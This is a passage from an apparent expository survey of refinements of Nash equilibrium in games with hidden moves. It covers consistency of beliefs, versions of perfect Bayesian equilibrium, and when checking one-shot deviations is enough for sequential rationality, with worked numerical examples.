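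Dilmé (2022), in *Lexicographic Numbers and Stability in Extensive Form Games*, uses a similar object, a pair of numbers that records how fast a probability shrinks and the factor in front. He adds rules for arithmetic, so that the sum of two pairs keeps only the term that shrinks more slowly. Every information set then has its own likelihood, and a belief is a node's likelihood divided by its set's. A sequence of mistakes could mix speeds as different as 1/log *n* and e^(−*n*), but Dilmé shows that simple powers of *n* can always reproduce the resulting beliefs.

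A third description uses no probabilities for the mistakes. Bonanno's *A characterization of sequential equilibrium in terms of AGM belief revision* starts from a theory of how a rational person changes their mind on learning something unexpected. All players share one ranking of the nodes by plausibility, and each player at an information set gives positive probability to exactly its most plausible nodes. Adding an action to a history never makes it more plausible, and at every node some action leaves plausibility unchanged. It must also be possible to give the nodes numbers that match the ranking, so that an action adds the same amount of implausibility at every node of its information set. Such rankings yield exactly the patterns of positive and zero probability that consistent assessments have. With the twins, each girl's giggle adds implausibility, so both giggling is always less plausible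 than either girl giggling alone.

Consistency is a strong requirement because players must agree in advance about which deviations are more likely, even among deviations that nobody expects to see.

### Can one hypothesis explain a surprise?

Kreps and Wilson offered an intuitive reason to accept consistency. A player who reaches an information set that the strategies exclude can hypothesize that a different strategy profile was played and calculate beliefs from it. Beliefs formed this way are structurally consistent, and Kreps and Wilson claimed that all consistent beliefs are structurally consistent. *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality* (Kreps and Ramey, 1987) gives a counterexample.

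The twins' game, whose tree is similar to one of theirs, shows how this can happen. One consistent belief gives probability 1/2 to each girl having giggled alone. Suppose a single profile explains this belief, in which the first girl giggles with probability *x* and the second, independently, with probability *y*. The belief gives no weight to both giggling, so *xy* must be zero, which means one of the girls never giggles. But then the profile cannot explain the probability of 1/2 that she giggled alone, so no values of *x* and *y* work.

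The parent's belief is the limit of a sequence of beliefs, each of which comes from an ordinary profile. If each girl giggles with probability 1/*n*, the chance that both are giggling, given that there is noise, is 1/(2*n* − 1). At *n* = 100 that is about half a percent, and the remaining probability is split equally between the two cases in which one girl giggles alone. No single profile produces the limiting belief.

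Kreps and Ramey show that the problem disappears if players can mix several hypotheses, such as "only the first girl giggles" and "only the second girl giggles". But such a mixture correlates the girls' behaviour, because a parent who learns that one slept must conclude that the other giggled. And once some correlation is acceptable, it is hard to say why consistency forbids other kinds. In an example from Milchtaich, four players each choose L or R, everyone's strategy is R, and a fifth player learns only that two of them chose L. Consistency allows him to think all six pairs equally likely, but not to give probability 1/2 to the pair 1 and 2 and probability 1/2 to the pair 3 and 4. Under independent mistakes, the probability of the pair 1 and 2 times that of the pair 3 and 4 must equal the probability of the pair 1 and 3 times that of the pair 2 and 4. Here the first product is 1/4 and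 the second is zero.

A hypothesis about past play can also conflict with the prediction of later play. In another game of Kreps and Ramey's, which Milchtaich works through, chance decides whether the players move in the order 1, 2, 3 or 3, 2, 1, and nobody learns the order. Players 1 and 3 can each quit or proceed, and Player 2 gets to move only if the player before her has proceeded. In every Nash equilibrium, Players 1 and 3 always quit. Player 2's equilibrium plan is optimal only if, when she gets to move, she thinks either of them could have moved before her. A single strategy profile can give her that belief only if both proceed with positive probability. But one of them still has to move after her, and under that profile he might proceed too, whereas sequential rationality requires her to assume that he will quit.

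Van Damme defends sequential equilibrium by rejecting the idea that players form new hypotheses during play. Rational players who could foresee the need to reassess the game would have done so at the start. If a strategy profile describes what everyone believes about everyone's behaviour, there is nothing to reassess. And a player who came to believe that the others were following a different profile ought to optimise against that profile, which is not what sequential rationality requires. These points answer the objection, but they also remove Kreps and Wilson's reason for consistency. Van Damme refers to Elon Kohlberg and Reny for another justification, which uses systems of probabilities that remain defined after impossible events.

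Milchtaich instead keeps only hypotheses that assume no more deviations than are needed to reach the information set. For the twins, these are "the first girl alone" and "the second girl alone". He proves that such hypotheses never predict further deviations and that every consistent belief is a mixture of them. His own concept, agnostic sequential equilibrium, requires a player's plan to be optimal under each of these hypotheses, or equivalently under every consistent belief. Such an equilibrium does not always exist. The game with Out has none if Out gives Player 1 more than 2, because he then always chooses Out, and no plan for Player 2 is best against both L and R.

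### Rationality after a surprise

The chain-store dispute is about whether to expect rational play from someone who has just played irrationally. It also applies to sequential rationality, and it predates sequential equilibrium. In *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, Rosenthal (1981) describes a game in which a player who gets to move has clear evidence that the other player is not following any Nash equilibrium strategy, and he asks whether the player with this evidence should ignore it.

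Van Damme illustrates the problem with a short game, a variation on one of Reny's. Player 1 can take $1 or leave it. If he leaves it, the sum doubles and Player 2 can take $2 or leave it. If she leaves it, Player 1 can take $4 or leave it. If he leaves the $4, each player gets $3. By backward induction, Player 1 would take the $4, so Player 2 would take the $2, and Player 1 therefore takes the $1 at the start.

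Suppose Player 1 leaves the first dollar. If Player 2 thinks he will leave the money again with probability above 2/3, she expects more than $2 from leaving it too. If Player 1 thinks she will reason this way with probability above 1/4, he expects more than $1 from leaving the first dollar and taking the $4 later. His odd move might be a mistake or a sound bet on how she will interpret it. Reny (1995) argues along these lines in *Rational Behaviour in Extensive-Form Games* that players can rationally depart from subgame perfection even if they all initially believe in one another's rationality, provided that this belief can break down during play.

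The usual reply uses Selten's mistakes. Player 1 is rational but his hand slipped, and a slip now doesn't change the chance of a slip later. If slips happen once in 100 moves, Player 2 expects about three cents from leaving the $2, so she takes it. *Uncertainty aversion and equilibrium in extensive games* grants that this account is logically consistent. But the account relies on the same independence assumption that keeps the parent from suspecting both twins. If people leave money on the table because of a lasting trait, such as generosity or confusion, the first surprise makes a second one more likely. An analyst who suspects such a trait can write it into the game as a chance move, as the models of the chain store do.

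Rosenthal preferred to drop the assumption of reliable rationality, at least for games with perfect information, and let players assign subjective probabilities to one another's later moves. He works through a longer game in which each player takes the better of two actions with a probability that rises with the payoff difference, from 0.5 up to 1. That probability is 0.9 at the last move and 0.78 at the move before. The doubts grow further back from the end, until players near the start continue with certainty, although in equilibrium they would stop at once. Reny (1992), in *Backward Induction, Normal Form Perfection and Explicable Equilibria*, instead relaxes sequential rationality, because it is hard to justify in subgames that play can reach only if somebody has already violated it.

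Van Damme would allow for a one-time mistake but not require one. He suggests that a solution can leave open what players do after irrational moves, and that it can include several strategy profiles. In the game with the doubling money, the requirements he considers lead to a set that includes a plan in which Player 2 leaves the $2 with probability 1/4, just enough to make Player 1 indifferent between taking and leaving the first dollar.

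## Can beliefs be fixed by updating rules instead of imagined mistakes?

Most applied work on games with hidden moves uses perfect Bayesian equilibrium instead of sequential equilibrium. A perfect Bayesian equilibrium is also a sequentially rational assessment, but beliefs after a surprise must follow updating rules instead of being derived from imagined mistakes. *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium* (Watson, 2025) gives several reasons for this preference. Suitable sequences of mistakes are hard to find, and analysts sometimes want to allow more beliefs than the sequences permit. Kreps and Wilson also defined sequential equilibrium only for finite games, whereas bidders in most auction models can bid any amount.

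But game theorists have never agreed on what the rules should be. In *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, Battigalli (2026) calls the result a "mess" in which economists widely use the concept without a common definition.

### When is Bayes' rule possible?

Papers often say only that players use Bayes' rule "whenever possible". *On the Notion of Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium* (González-Díaz and Meléndez-Jiménez, 2010) shows that this can mean two different things even in a small game. Player 1 chooses U or D, and Player 2 sees the choice and answers *u* or *d*. Player 3 moves unless they chose D and *d*, but he does not know which of the other three combinations occurred. Player 1's strategy is D, and Player 2's is to answer *d* to either move.

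Player 3's information set is off the path, so on one reading Bayes' rule cannot be applied there and he may believe anything. On the other reading, he can still reason that if Player 1 played U, Player 2 must have answered *d*. He should then give (U, *u*) probability zero, but he may divide the probability in any way between (U, *d*) and (D, *u*), each of which requires one deviation.

González-Díaz and Meléndez-Jiménez find the second reading more natural, but they doubt that a general definition based on it would be easy to use, so they propose a weaker concept, simple perfect Bayesian equilibrium. It applies to information sets after which every player who moves knows that play has passed through the set. The analyst treats the rest of the tree as a new game, in which chance first picks a node in the set according to the mover's beliefs. Play in this new game must be a weak sequential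 equilibrium. Since every subgame starts at such a set, every simple perfect Bayesian equilibrium is subgame perfect. The concept does not rule out the belief in (U, *u*), because Player 3 cannot tell whether Player 1 played U.

### Private types and public actions

Fudenberg and Tirole (1991), in *Perfect Bayesian equilibrium and sequential equilibrium*, made the updating rules precise for multi-stage games with observed actions and independent types. Chance first draws each player's type independently. A type is private information, such as a firm's costs. In each stage, the players choose actions at the same time, and then everyone sees all the actions.

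Subgame perfection adds nothing to Nash equilibrium in these games, as Manea notes in *14.126 Game Theory*, because the players never learn each other's types and so no stage after the first starts a subgame. But once an analyst specifies what the players believe about the types, the rest of the game can be tested for equilibrium as if it did. Fudenberg and Tirole's rules for those beliefs, in Watson's summary, are:

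1. After each stage, beliefs about a player's type depend only on what was public before the stage and on that player's own action in it.
2. Players update these beliefs by Bayes' rule wherever it applies, including after earlier surprises.
3. Beliefs treat the types of different players as independent.

To see what the second rule adds, suppose Player 1 makes a move that neither of his two types would make, and the others then think the types equally likely. In the next stage, the first type plays *x* with probability 3/4 and the second with probability 1/4. If Player 1 plays *x*, the others must give the first type a probability of 3/4. Weak sequential equilibrium would let them hold any belief about his type, because the history has probability zero.

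Game theorists call the principle behind the first rule "no signalling what you don't know". In an example from Battigalli, only Player 1 knows his type. He unexpectedly plays D, and then Player 2 unexpectedly plays *c*. Under Bayes' rule alone, Players 2 and 3 could draw different conclusions about Player 1's type from D, and Player 3 could change his conclusion on seeing *c*. But Player 2 knows no more about the type than Player 3 does, so her move gives Player 3 no reason to change his mind. Stricter versions of perfect Bayesian equilibrium therefore require players with the same information to hold the same beliefs, and Player 3 to keep his belief after *c*.

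Every sequential equilibrium of these games satisfies Fudenberg and Tirole's rules. If Player 2 plays *c* by mistake, the probability of the mistake is the same for every type of Player 1, so it cancels in Bayes' rule. The converse holds only under stronger conditions. Fudenberg and Tirole also extended their rules to general games and claimed that the extended rules were equivalent to consistency, but Battigalli's *Strategic Independence and Perfect Bayesian Equilibria* (1996) showed that they are weaker.

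### Ranking what might have happened

Bonanno's version, in *AGM-consistency and perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Part I* (2010), covers every finite game. It starts from the plausibility order that his later work uses to characterise sequential equilibrium, but does not require numbers to measure the distances between ranks. The strategies give positive probability to exactly those actions that leave a history as plausible as before, and the player to move still treats only the most plausible nodes as possible.

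This settles what Player 3 must believe in González-Díaz and Meléndez-Jiménez's game. Player 2's strategy is to answer U with *d*, so (U, *d*) is as plausible as U, and (U, *u*) is less plausible. Player 3 must therefore give (U, *u*) probability zero.

The plausibility order determines which nodes are possible but not how likely each one is. Bonanno also requires a single probability distribution for the histories at each level of plausibility, which must agree with the strategies and from which every belief about nodes at that level must follow. In one of his examples, Player 1's strategy is *c*, which ends the game. If he plays *a*, Player 2 moves before Player 3; if he plays *b*, the order is reversed. Neither Player 2 nor Player 3 knows who moves first. Player 2's strategy is *d*, and Player 3's is *f* with probability 1/3 and *g* with probability 2/3. Suppose the distribution makes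 *b* three times as likely as *a*.

| Player to move | What may have happened | Belief |
|---|---|---|
| Player 2 | *a* | 1/4 |
| Player 2 | *b*, then *f* | 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4 |
| Player 2 | *b*, then *g* | 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2 |
| Player 3 | *b* | 3/4 |
| Player 3 | *a*, then *d* | 1/4 |
| Player 3 | *a*, then *e* | 0 |

The analyst could have chosen another ratio of *a* to *b*, but it would have to be the same for both players.

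A perfect Bayesian equilibrium in Bonanno's sense is a sequentially rational assessment that meets these conditions. Bonanno proves that its strategies are always subgame perfect. Inside a subgame, the most plausible histories are those the strategies produce from its first node, so players who start there hold the beliefs given by Bayes' rule. The hidden entry game shows that some subgame perfect equilibria are not part of any perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Every sequential equilibrium is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, but some perfect Bayesian equilibria are not sequential.

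In Bonanno's counterexample, Player 1 chooses *a*, *b* or *c*, and his strategy is *c*. If he does not play *c*, Player 2 chooses between *d*, which is her strategy, and *e*, without knowing whether he played *a* or *b*. If she plays *e*, the next mover also does not know whether he played *a* or *b*. In the equilibrium, Player 2 would be certain that he had played *a*, but the next mover would be certain that he had played *b*. A plausibility order can produce this reversal by ranking *a* as more plausible than *b*, but *b* followed by *e* as more plausible than *a* followed by *e*.

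Imagined mistakes cannot produce this reversal in beliefs. If Player 1 mistakenly plays *a* with probability *p* and *b* with probability *q*, and Player 2 plays *e* with probability *r*, the next mover's belief in *a* is *pr*/(*pr* + *qr*) = *p*/(*p* + *q*), the same as Player 2's. Player 2 did not know which move Player 1 had made, so reversing the belief would mean treating her action as a signal of something she didn't know.

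Bonanno can exclude such reversals by adding three conditions. If one node of an information set is at least as plausible as another, this must still hold after the same action is taken at both. If one action is at least as plausible as another at one node, it must be at least as plausible at every node of the set. Where the nodes have positive probability before and after an action, their relative probabilities must not change, so beliefs of 1/2 and 1/2 cannot become 1/4 and 3/4. The resulting concept, independent perfect Bayesian equilibrium, is strictly weaker than sequential equilibrium and strictly stronger than Bonanno's basic version.

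### A sender who knows nothing

Watson shows how much can depend on such conditions with an example from information design, the study of how one person can influence another by choosing what the other will learn. The state is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A sender who does not see the state picks an experiment, which produces outcome 0 or 1 with probabilities that depend on the state. The receiver sees the chosen experiment and its outcome, but not the state, and takes action 0 or 1. Action 0 gives her a payoff of 0, while action 1 gives her 1 in state 1 and −2 in state 0. The sender always wants her to take action 1.

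If the receiver believes in state 1 with probability β, action 1 is worth β − 2(1 − β) = 3β − 2 to her, so she is indifferent at β = 2/3. Consider experiments that always produce outcome 1 in state 1 and produce it with probability *x* in state 0. After outcome 1, Bayes' rule gives her a belief of

β = (1/2) / (1/2 + *x*/2) = 1/(1 + *x*),

which is at least 2/3 when *x* is at most 1/2. Outcome 1 occurs with probability (1 + *x*)/2, so the sender's best choice is *x* = 1/2. The receiver then takes action 1 with probability 3/4, provided she does so when indifferent. If the experiment revealed the state, she would take it with probability only 1/2.

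Papers on information design usually stop here, because they calculate the receiver's reply to each experiment as if the sender had not chosen it. But the full game also has a weak sequential equilibrium in which the sender picks the experiment that reveals the state. If he picked the experiment with *x* = 1/2 instead and it produced outcome 1, the receiver would be certain of state 0 and take action 0. Suppose she reacts this way after every unexpected experiment whose outcome was possible in state 0. She then takes action 1 only in state 1, so no deviation can give the sender more than the 1/2 he already gets.

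The receiver treats the choice of experiment as evidence about the state, although the sender did not know the state when he chose. Subgame perfection does not rule out this belief, because the sender's information set contains two nodes and the game has no proper subgame. Fudenberg and Tirole's original definition does not cover the game. Bonanno's basic conditions permit the belief even if the number of experiments is finite, because the two states are equally plausible at first but "state 0, then this experiment" may be ranked as more plausible than "state 1, then this experiment". His first independence condition rules out that ranking. In a finite version, sequential equilibrium also rules out the belief, since the sender is equally likely to pick the experiment by mistake in either state, and he chooses an experiment close to *x* = 1/2.

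Watson looked at ten articles on games of this kind, published in five leading economics journals in 2022 and 2023. By his count, one uses perfect Bayesian equilibrium without defining it formally, and seven analyse only part of the game. He says a 1996 article of his own also analyses only part of the game. Such papers may have the right answer, but they need an unstated assumption about beliefs.

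### Updating one part at a time

Watson's own condition, plain consistency, supplies the assumption. He describes a player's belief as a probability distribution over complete strategy profiles, including chance's moves, so that it has separate parts for separate choices. Suppose the player considers two parts independent and then learns one fact about each. If one of the facts had probability zero, Bayes' rule fails for the two together. Plain consistency still requires the player to apply it to the other part:

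new probability of *X* = old probability of (*X* and *E*) / old probability of *E*,

where *E* is the fact about that part and *X* is any event that concerns it. The player must also go on treating the parts as independent.

For example, Player 3 is certain that Player 1 will play *a*, and expects Player 2 to play *c*, *d* or *e* with probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. He then learns that Player 1 played *b* and that Player 2 did not play *c*. He had given *b* probability zero, but Player 1's move is irrelevant to what Player 2 played, so he should assign probability 0.2/0.8 = 1/4 to *d* and 3/4 to *e*. Watson points out that Bonanno's basic concept does not determine these probabilities.

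In the experiment game, Watson imagines that chance runs every possible experiment in advance and that the sender only selects which result to show. The receiver then learns that the sender selected the experiment with *x* = 1/2, a choice that had probability zero, and that its result was 1, which had probability 3/4. Bayes' rule applies to the result and gives state 1 a probability of 2/3. The sender therefore chooses this experiment in every equilibrium that satisfies the condition. If the sender knew something about the state, his deviation could reveal only what he knew.

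Even a moderate form of plain consistency implies subgame perfection. Before a subgame starts, nobody has learned anything about the choices inside it, so the players enter it still expecting everyone to follow the equilibrium strategies. Every sequential equilibrium satisfies plain consistency. Plain consistency is easier to check than consistency because it compares only one player's successive information sets. An analyst can also impose it on just the parts of a game where it matters.

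However, Watson's concept allows two players who see the same surprise to explain it differently, which Bonanno's shared plausibility order rules out. Watson's concept is therefore stronger than Bonanno's basic version in one respect and weaker in another.

### Should a surprise about one player affect beliefs about another?

Fudenberg and Tirole's rules and plain consistency both assume that deviations are unrelated in some way. *Conditional Probability Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium* (Merotto and Wolitzky, 2026) questions this assumption with a game between three firms. If *n* firms invest, each of them earns *n* − 3/2, and a firm that doesn't invest earns nothing. Firms A and B choose at the same time, and firm C sees only B's choice before choosing. In equilibrium all three invest.

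Suppose C sees B stay out. Investing then gives C a payoff of 1/2 if A invested and −1/2 if A did not, so C should invest only if it thinks the probability that A invested is at least 1/2. In a sequential equilibrium, C is still certain that A invested. But C could reasonably suspect that some shock hit both A and B, in which case staying out is sensible.

Merotto and Wolitzky's concept allows this suspicion. After an event of probability zero, players may form any common belief, as long as from then on they use Bayes' rule and expect everyone to follow the equilibrium strategies. In terms of mistakes, the concept differs from sequential equilibrium by allowing mistakes at different information sets to be correlated. Merotto and Wolitzky rank several concepts, including this one, by strength. Each concept in the table allows every equilibrium that the one above it allows, and in some games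 more.

| Concept, strongest first | Requirement for beliefs after a surprise |
|---|---|
| Sequential equilibrium | They are limits of beliefs that independent mistakes generate |
| Perfect Bayesian equilibrium with strategic independence (Battigalli) | News about one player's strategy does not change beliefs about another's |
| Perfect Bayesian equilibrium with no signalling what you don't know (Fudenberg and Tirole) | A player's action does not signal information that the player lacked |
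| Conditional probability perfect Bayesian equilibrium (Merotto and Wolitzky) | They are common to all players and follow Bayes' rule until the next surprise |
| Almost perfect Bayesian equilibrium (George Mailath) | They follow Bayes' rule between information sets whenever the later one has positive probability given the beliefs at the earlier one |

All five imply subgame perfection, because the weakest does. Every finite game also has an equilibrium of each kind, because it has a sequential equilibrium.

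Strategic independence and the no-signalling rule differ only slightly. Merotto and Wolitzky show the difference by changing the investment game so that B can stay out, invest a little or invest a lot, and A and B both stay out in equilibrium. C now sees what A did and whether B invested, but not how much. If B invests, the no-signalling rule lets C's guess about the amount depend on what A did, even though B could not see A's choice. Strategic independence forbids this. Battigalli proves that strategic independence is equivalent to consistency in games where a player who reaches an unexpected information set can always tell who deviated. In other games it can be weaker than consistency, as a counterexample by Elon Kohlberg and Reny shows.

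Watson's concept does not fit into this order. It accepts some equilibria that Merotto and Wolitzky's concept rejects, because it lets players disagree after a surprise. It also rejects some that theirs accepts, because it keeps independent parts of a belief separate.

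## Is it enough to check one information set at a time?

Sequential rationality compares a player's plan with every alternative plan. A player who may have to choose between two actions at each of ten successive information sets has 1,024 complete plans, but checking one action at a time would take only ten comparisons. This shorter check is always enough under perfect information, but with hidden moves a plan can pass it even though the player would want to abandon that plan at the start.

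### The principle under perfect information

The one-shot deviation principle is the rule that checking one-shot deviations is enough to verify subgame perfection. Its proof starts with a supposedly better plan and restores the original actions one by one, working backwards from the end. If no one-shot deviation raises the payoff, restoring an action never lowers the payoff at an earlier node, because that payoff includes the later node's payoff multiplied by the probability of reaching it.

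Ray's *More on The One-Shot Deviation Principle* traces the idea to David Blackwell's 1965 work on dynamic programming, the mathematics of decisions made in sequence. It carries over to games because a player who takes the others' strategies as given faces an ordinary decision tree. Ray's version also covers infinite trees if payoffs are continuous, meaning that what happens very late has little effect on them. Without continuity the principle can fail. Suppose someone can quit on any day for a payoff of 0, and gets 1 for never quitting. No single change improves the plan to quit at every opportunity, because someone who continues today will still quit tomorrow and get 0. But never quitting gives 1.

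The principle also holds when players move simultaneously within a stage, as long as everyone sees the results before the next stage. *Rational Planning in Multistage Games* (Battigalli, 2026) gives an example in which Player 1 can stay out for a payoff of 2 or enter a game where both players choose at once. She thinks Player 2 is equally likely to make either choice, so after entering, one of her actions has an expected payoff of 3/2 and the other 1/2. Two local comparisons are enough to find her best plan. She chooses the action with the higher expected payoff, then compares 3/2 with 2 and stays out.

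Battigalli treats this step-by-step reasoning as the basic idea of rational planning. The player predicts her own later choices and responds to them, as in an equilibrium between her present and future selves. This gives the best overall plan when her preferences are dynamically consistent, as they are under expected payoffs with ordinary updating. The beliefs in an assessment can make her preferences dynamically inconsistent, even though the payoffs never change.

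### A plan that passes every single check

Chance picks a state, H or T, with equal probability. The game's only player never sees the state. She can stop or go on. If she goes on, she chooses *a* or *b*.

| Plan | Payoff in H | Payoff in T | Expected payoff at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Go on, then *a* | 1 | −3 | −1 |
| Go on, then *b* | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The best plan is to go on and choose *b*. But she could instead have the plan "stop, then *a*" and a belief system in which she gives each state probability 1/2 at first and would be certain of H after going on. Since she plans to stop, her second information set is off the path, so Bayes' rule on the path doesn't restrict her belief there.

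At the second set, *a* is worth 1 to her and *b* is worth 0.5, so she can't gain by changing *a* to *b*. At the first set, changing "stop" to "go on" while keeping *a* would lower her payoff from 0 to −1. The plan passes both checks, although she could get 0.5 by changing both actions.

She doesn't have to be certain of H. If she would give H probability *q* after going on, *a* is worth *q* − 3(1 − *q*) = 4*q* − 3, which is at least 0.5 when *q* is 7/8 or more. Any such belief lets the bad plan pass the one-at-a-time check. The problem is that her odds change after she goes on, though nothing has happened except her own move, so *a* is a bad bet from the start but looks like a good one later.

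The plan fails full sequential rationality, which compares whole plans at the first set. When *q* is above 7/8, no plan is optimal at both sets, because the best plan at the first is to go on and then play *b*, while the best action at the second is *a*. Checking only single actions is a weaker condition, usually called local sequential rationality. With unrestricted off-path beliefs, a profile can satisfy it without being a Nash equilibrium.

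*Symbolic Computation of Sequential Equilibria* gives another example, in which a player who changed her action at a later information set would lower her expected payoff there from 2 to 0 but raise her expected payoff at an earlier one from 1 to 2.

### Updating from one's own earlier beliefs

Hendon, Jacobsen and Sloth (1992), in *The One-Deviation Principle for Sequential Rationality*, found a weak condition on beliefs that restores the principle. The condition, which the 1996 journal version made standard under the name pre-consistency, requires a player's later beliefs to follow from her own earlier ones wherever Bayes' rule allows it. Suppose information set *J* comes after information set *I* of the same player. Each node *k* in *J* then follows one node *h* in *I*. Write π(*k*) for the probability that chance and the other players make their moves on the way from *h* to *k*. The belief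 at *J* has to be

μ(*k*) = μ(*h*) × π(*k*) / (the sum of the same product over all nodes in *J*),

whenever the sum is positive.

The formula leaves out the player's own moves. Under perfect recall, the same sequence of her own actions leads to every node in *J*, so the probability of those actions would cancel, and she can omit it even if her strategy makes it zero. This cancellation fails if she forgets her own moves. In the stop-or-go game, nobody else moves between the two sets, so π is 1 at both nodes and her belief must stay at 1/2. Then *a* is worth −1 at the second set, so the plan "stop, then *a*" fails the check there.

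A version with some news along the way shows why the condition is enough. Suppose that after she goes on, she always gets to choose in H, but only with probability 1/3 in T, and that the game otherwise ends with a payoff of 0. If she does get to choose, her belief in H must be

(1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/3) = 3/4.

At this belief, *a* is worth 0 and *b* is worth 0.5. From the start, she has a 2/3 chance of getting to choose, so "go on, then *a*" is worth 2/3 × 0 = 0 and "go on, then *b*" is worth 2/3 × 0.5 = 1/3. These values match the table of payoffs. With updated beliefs, the value of a later information set is the same whether the player calculates it on arrival or in advance, so an action that is better on arrival is also better in advance. The backwards proof then works as it does under perfect information, with information sets in place of nodes. If the changed plan never reaches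 a later set, changing the action there makes no difference.

In *A Note on the One-Deviation Property in Extensive Form Games* (2002), Andrés Perea shows how much further the condition can be weakened. In his definition, an assessment has the one-deviation property if, for all possible payoffs at the end nodes, a player who can't gain by changing the action at any one information set can't gain by changing actions at several. He proves that a slightly weaker condition, updating consistency, is necessary and sufficient for this property.

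The words "for all possible payoffs" matter because an assessment with odd beliefs may still pass under particular payoffs. If *a* paid more than *b* in both states, for example, the player would choose it whatever she believed, so a jump in her belief would do no harm. But for any failure to update, there are some payoffs under which the single checks miss a better plan. Suppose her belief in H moves only from 0.5 to 0.6 after she goes on. Let *a* pay 1 in H and −1.2 in T, and let *b* pay 0.05 in both. After going on, she values *a* at 0.12, so she prefers it to *b*. At the start, she values going on with *a* at −0.1, so she stops. Both single checks pass, but she misses the 0.05 she could have had by going on and choosing *b*.

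Consistency in Kreps and Wilson's sense implies pre-consistency, so the short check is always valid for sequential equilibrium. This is what lets *Symbolic Computation of Sequential Equilibria* write sequential rationality as a finite list of polynomial conditions. At each information set *I*, the expected payoff from an action *c* can't exceed *U*(*I*), and

(probability of *c*) × (expected payoff from *c* − *U*(*I*)) = 0,

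so that the player uses only actions that reach the maximum. The list has two conditions for each action, not one for each plan.

Watson's definition of perfect Bayesian equilibrium defines sequential rationality by single deviations. He proves that, under a condition he calls minimal consistency, this is equivalent to comparing whole continuation plans. Minimal consistency is nearly the same as Perea's condition. Milchtaich shows that agnostic sequential equilibrium, which doesn't fix a belief system, also has the one-deviation property. His players consider only hypotheses with no unnecessary deviations. The stop-or-go player can explain why she is at her second information set by her own decision to go on, without assuming any other deviation, so the two states remain equally likely.

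These conditions are about a single player's beliefs over time, so they do little to exclude unreasonable beliefs in general. In the three-player game with the strategies (L, B, *l*), Player 3 believed that Player 2 had probably played T, although Player 2's strategy was B. Every player in that game moves only once, so no one has an earlier belief to update, and changing one action changes a player's whole plan. The one-deviation property therefore holds trivially, but the equilibrium still isn't subgame perfect.

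### One agent for each information set

The stop-or-go example has a version without beliefs, which uses Selten's agent normal form. In this form, a separate agent with the player's payoffs chooses at each information set. A profile is a Nash equilibrium of the agent normal form if no agent can gain, judged from the start of the game, by changing its own choice.

In the agent normal form, the stop-or-go player becomes two agents, one for each choice. If the first stops and the second would choose *a*, both get 0. The first would get −1 if it alone switched to going on. The second never moves, so switching to *b* would leave its payoff at 0. Neither agent gains by changing its own choice, so this is a Nash equilibrium of the agent normal form. It isn't a Nash equilibrium of the original game, because one player controls both choices there and gains by changing them together.

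Every Nash equilibrium of the game is also one of the agent normal form, which merely considers fewer deviations. As the example shows, the converse fails. Cao and Dang point to textbook warnings about this by Myerson and Bonanno. Selten's own concept avoids the problem because of its mistakes. If the first agent sometimes goes on by accident, the second agent has a real choice to make, and it prefers *b* by a wide margin. The first agent then wants to go on. (Treating a player as separate agents does have another effect under mistakes, since each agent has to allow for errors by the player's later agents.)

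The payoff function shows the difficulty geometrically. Let *g* be the probability that the player goes on and *r* the probability that she would then choose *a*. Her expected payoff is

*g* × (0.5 − 1.5*r*).

At *g* = 0 and *r* = 1, no small change in either probability, or in both at once, raises the payoff above 0. The maximum is at *g* = 1 and *r* = 0. A player's payoff can have a local peak like this because her probabilities at successive information sets are multiplied together. A search that improves one probability at a time can get stuck at such a peak. Here it gets stuck at *g* = 0 whenever *r* is above 1/3.

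Myerson's remedy was to find a Nash equilibrium of the agent normal form and then check it against all the complete plans of the original players. This is correct, but it requires checking the long list of plans that the local check was supposed to avoid.

### Local conditions that do give Nash equilibrium

Cao and Dang's characterisation uses only local comparisons. Besides the strategy profile being tested, β, it needs a second profile, β*, and a belief system.

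 The belief system must be self-independent: each player's belief at an information set comes from the probabilities of chance's and the other players' moves under β, and it leaves out the player's own moves. Where those probabilities are all zero, any belief is allowed. Three requirements then replace the comparison of complete plans:

1. At every information set, β* uses only actions that are best given the beliefs, on the assumption that the player will follow β* at her own later sets and that everyone else follows β.
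2. At every information set that play reaches under β, β also uses only actions that are best in this sense, again with β* describing her own later choices.
3. The beliefs are self-independent.

Cao and Dang prove that β is a Nash equilibrium exactly when some β* and some beliefs meet these requirements together with it.

In the stop-or-go game, the self-independent belief at the second set is 1/2, whatever the player plans at the first, so β* must choose *b* there. At the first set, the player therefore compares stopping with going on and then choosing *b*, not *a*, so β must go on. Play then reaches the second set, where β must also choose *b*. This rules out the bad plan by considering only one action at a time.

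The second profile is necessary because a Nash equilibrium may include a bad plan for a position that play never reaches. Suppose *b* had a payoff of −0.5 in both states. Stopping would then be the player's best choice, and "stop, then *a*" would be a Nash equilibrium, even though *a* is worth −1 at the second set, less than *b*. Requiring β to be locally optimal everywhere would wrongly exclude this equilibrium. It satisfies Cao and Dang's conditions, with β* choosing *b* at the second set. Similarly, in the hidden entry game, the incumbent fights in β and accommodates in β*. The entrant stays out because other players respond to β.

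If β and β* must be the same, the conditions define a stricter concept that Cao and Dang call semi-sequential equilibrium. It rules out the incumbent's threat, because fighting is never locally optimal. But self-independence is weaker than pre-consistency when another player can prevent the stop-or-go game from being reached. Suppose he moves first and his strategy is to end play at once. The probability of reaching either of the stop-or-go player's information sets is then zero whatever she does, so self-independence permits any belief at both, including a jump from 1/2 to certainty of H. The plan "stop, then *a*" passes the local checks again. This doesn't matter for Nash equilibrium, which ignores positions that only another player's deviation can reach. Sequential rationality does apply there, so her later belief needs to follow from her earlier one.

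Cao and Dang also obtain subgame-perfect equilibrium by imposing their conditions within every subgame. Because each local problem is linear in the probabilities at one information set, they can use Kakutani's theorem to prove directly from the game tree that a Nash equilibrium in behaviour strategies exists. The usual proof goes through the full list of plans because the set of a player's best behaviour strategies needn't be convex. Mixing two best replies separately at each information set may not produce a best reply.

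## Can the conditions be solved backwards from the end of the game?

The one-shot check tests a given assessment but does not produce one. Under perfect information, backward induction finds one in a single pass, but with hidden moves it can get stuck even in a game with only two moves.

### A guessing game with a hidden choice

Player 1 chooses H or T, and Player 2 guesses which. If Player 2 guesses right, Player 2 gets 1 and Player 1 gets 0. If Player 2 guesses wrong, Player 2 gets 0, and Player 1 gets 2 if he chose H and 1 if he chose T.

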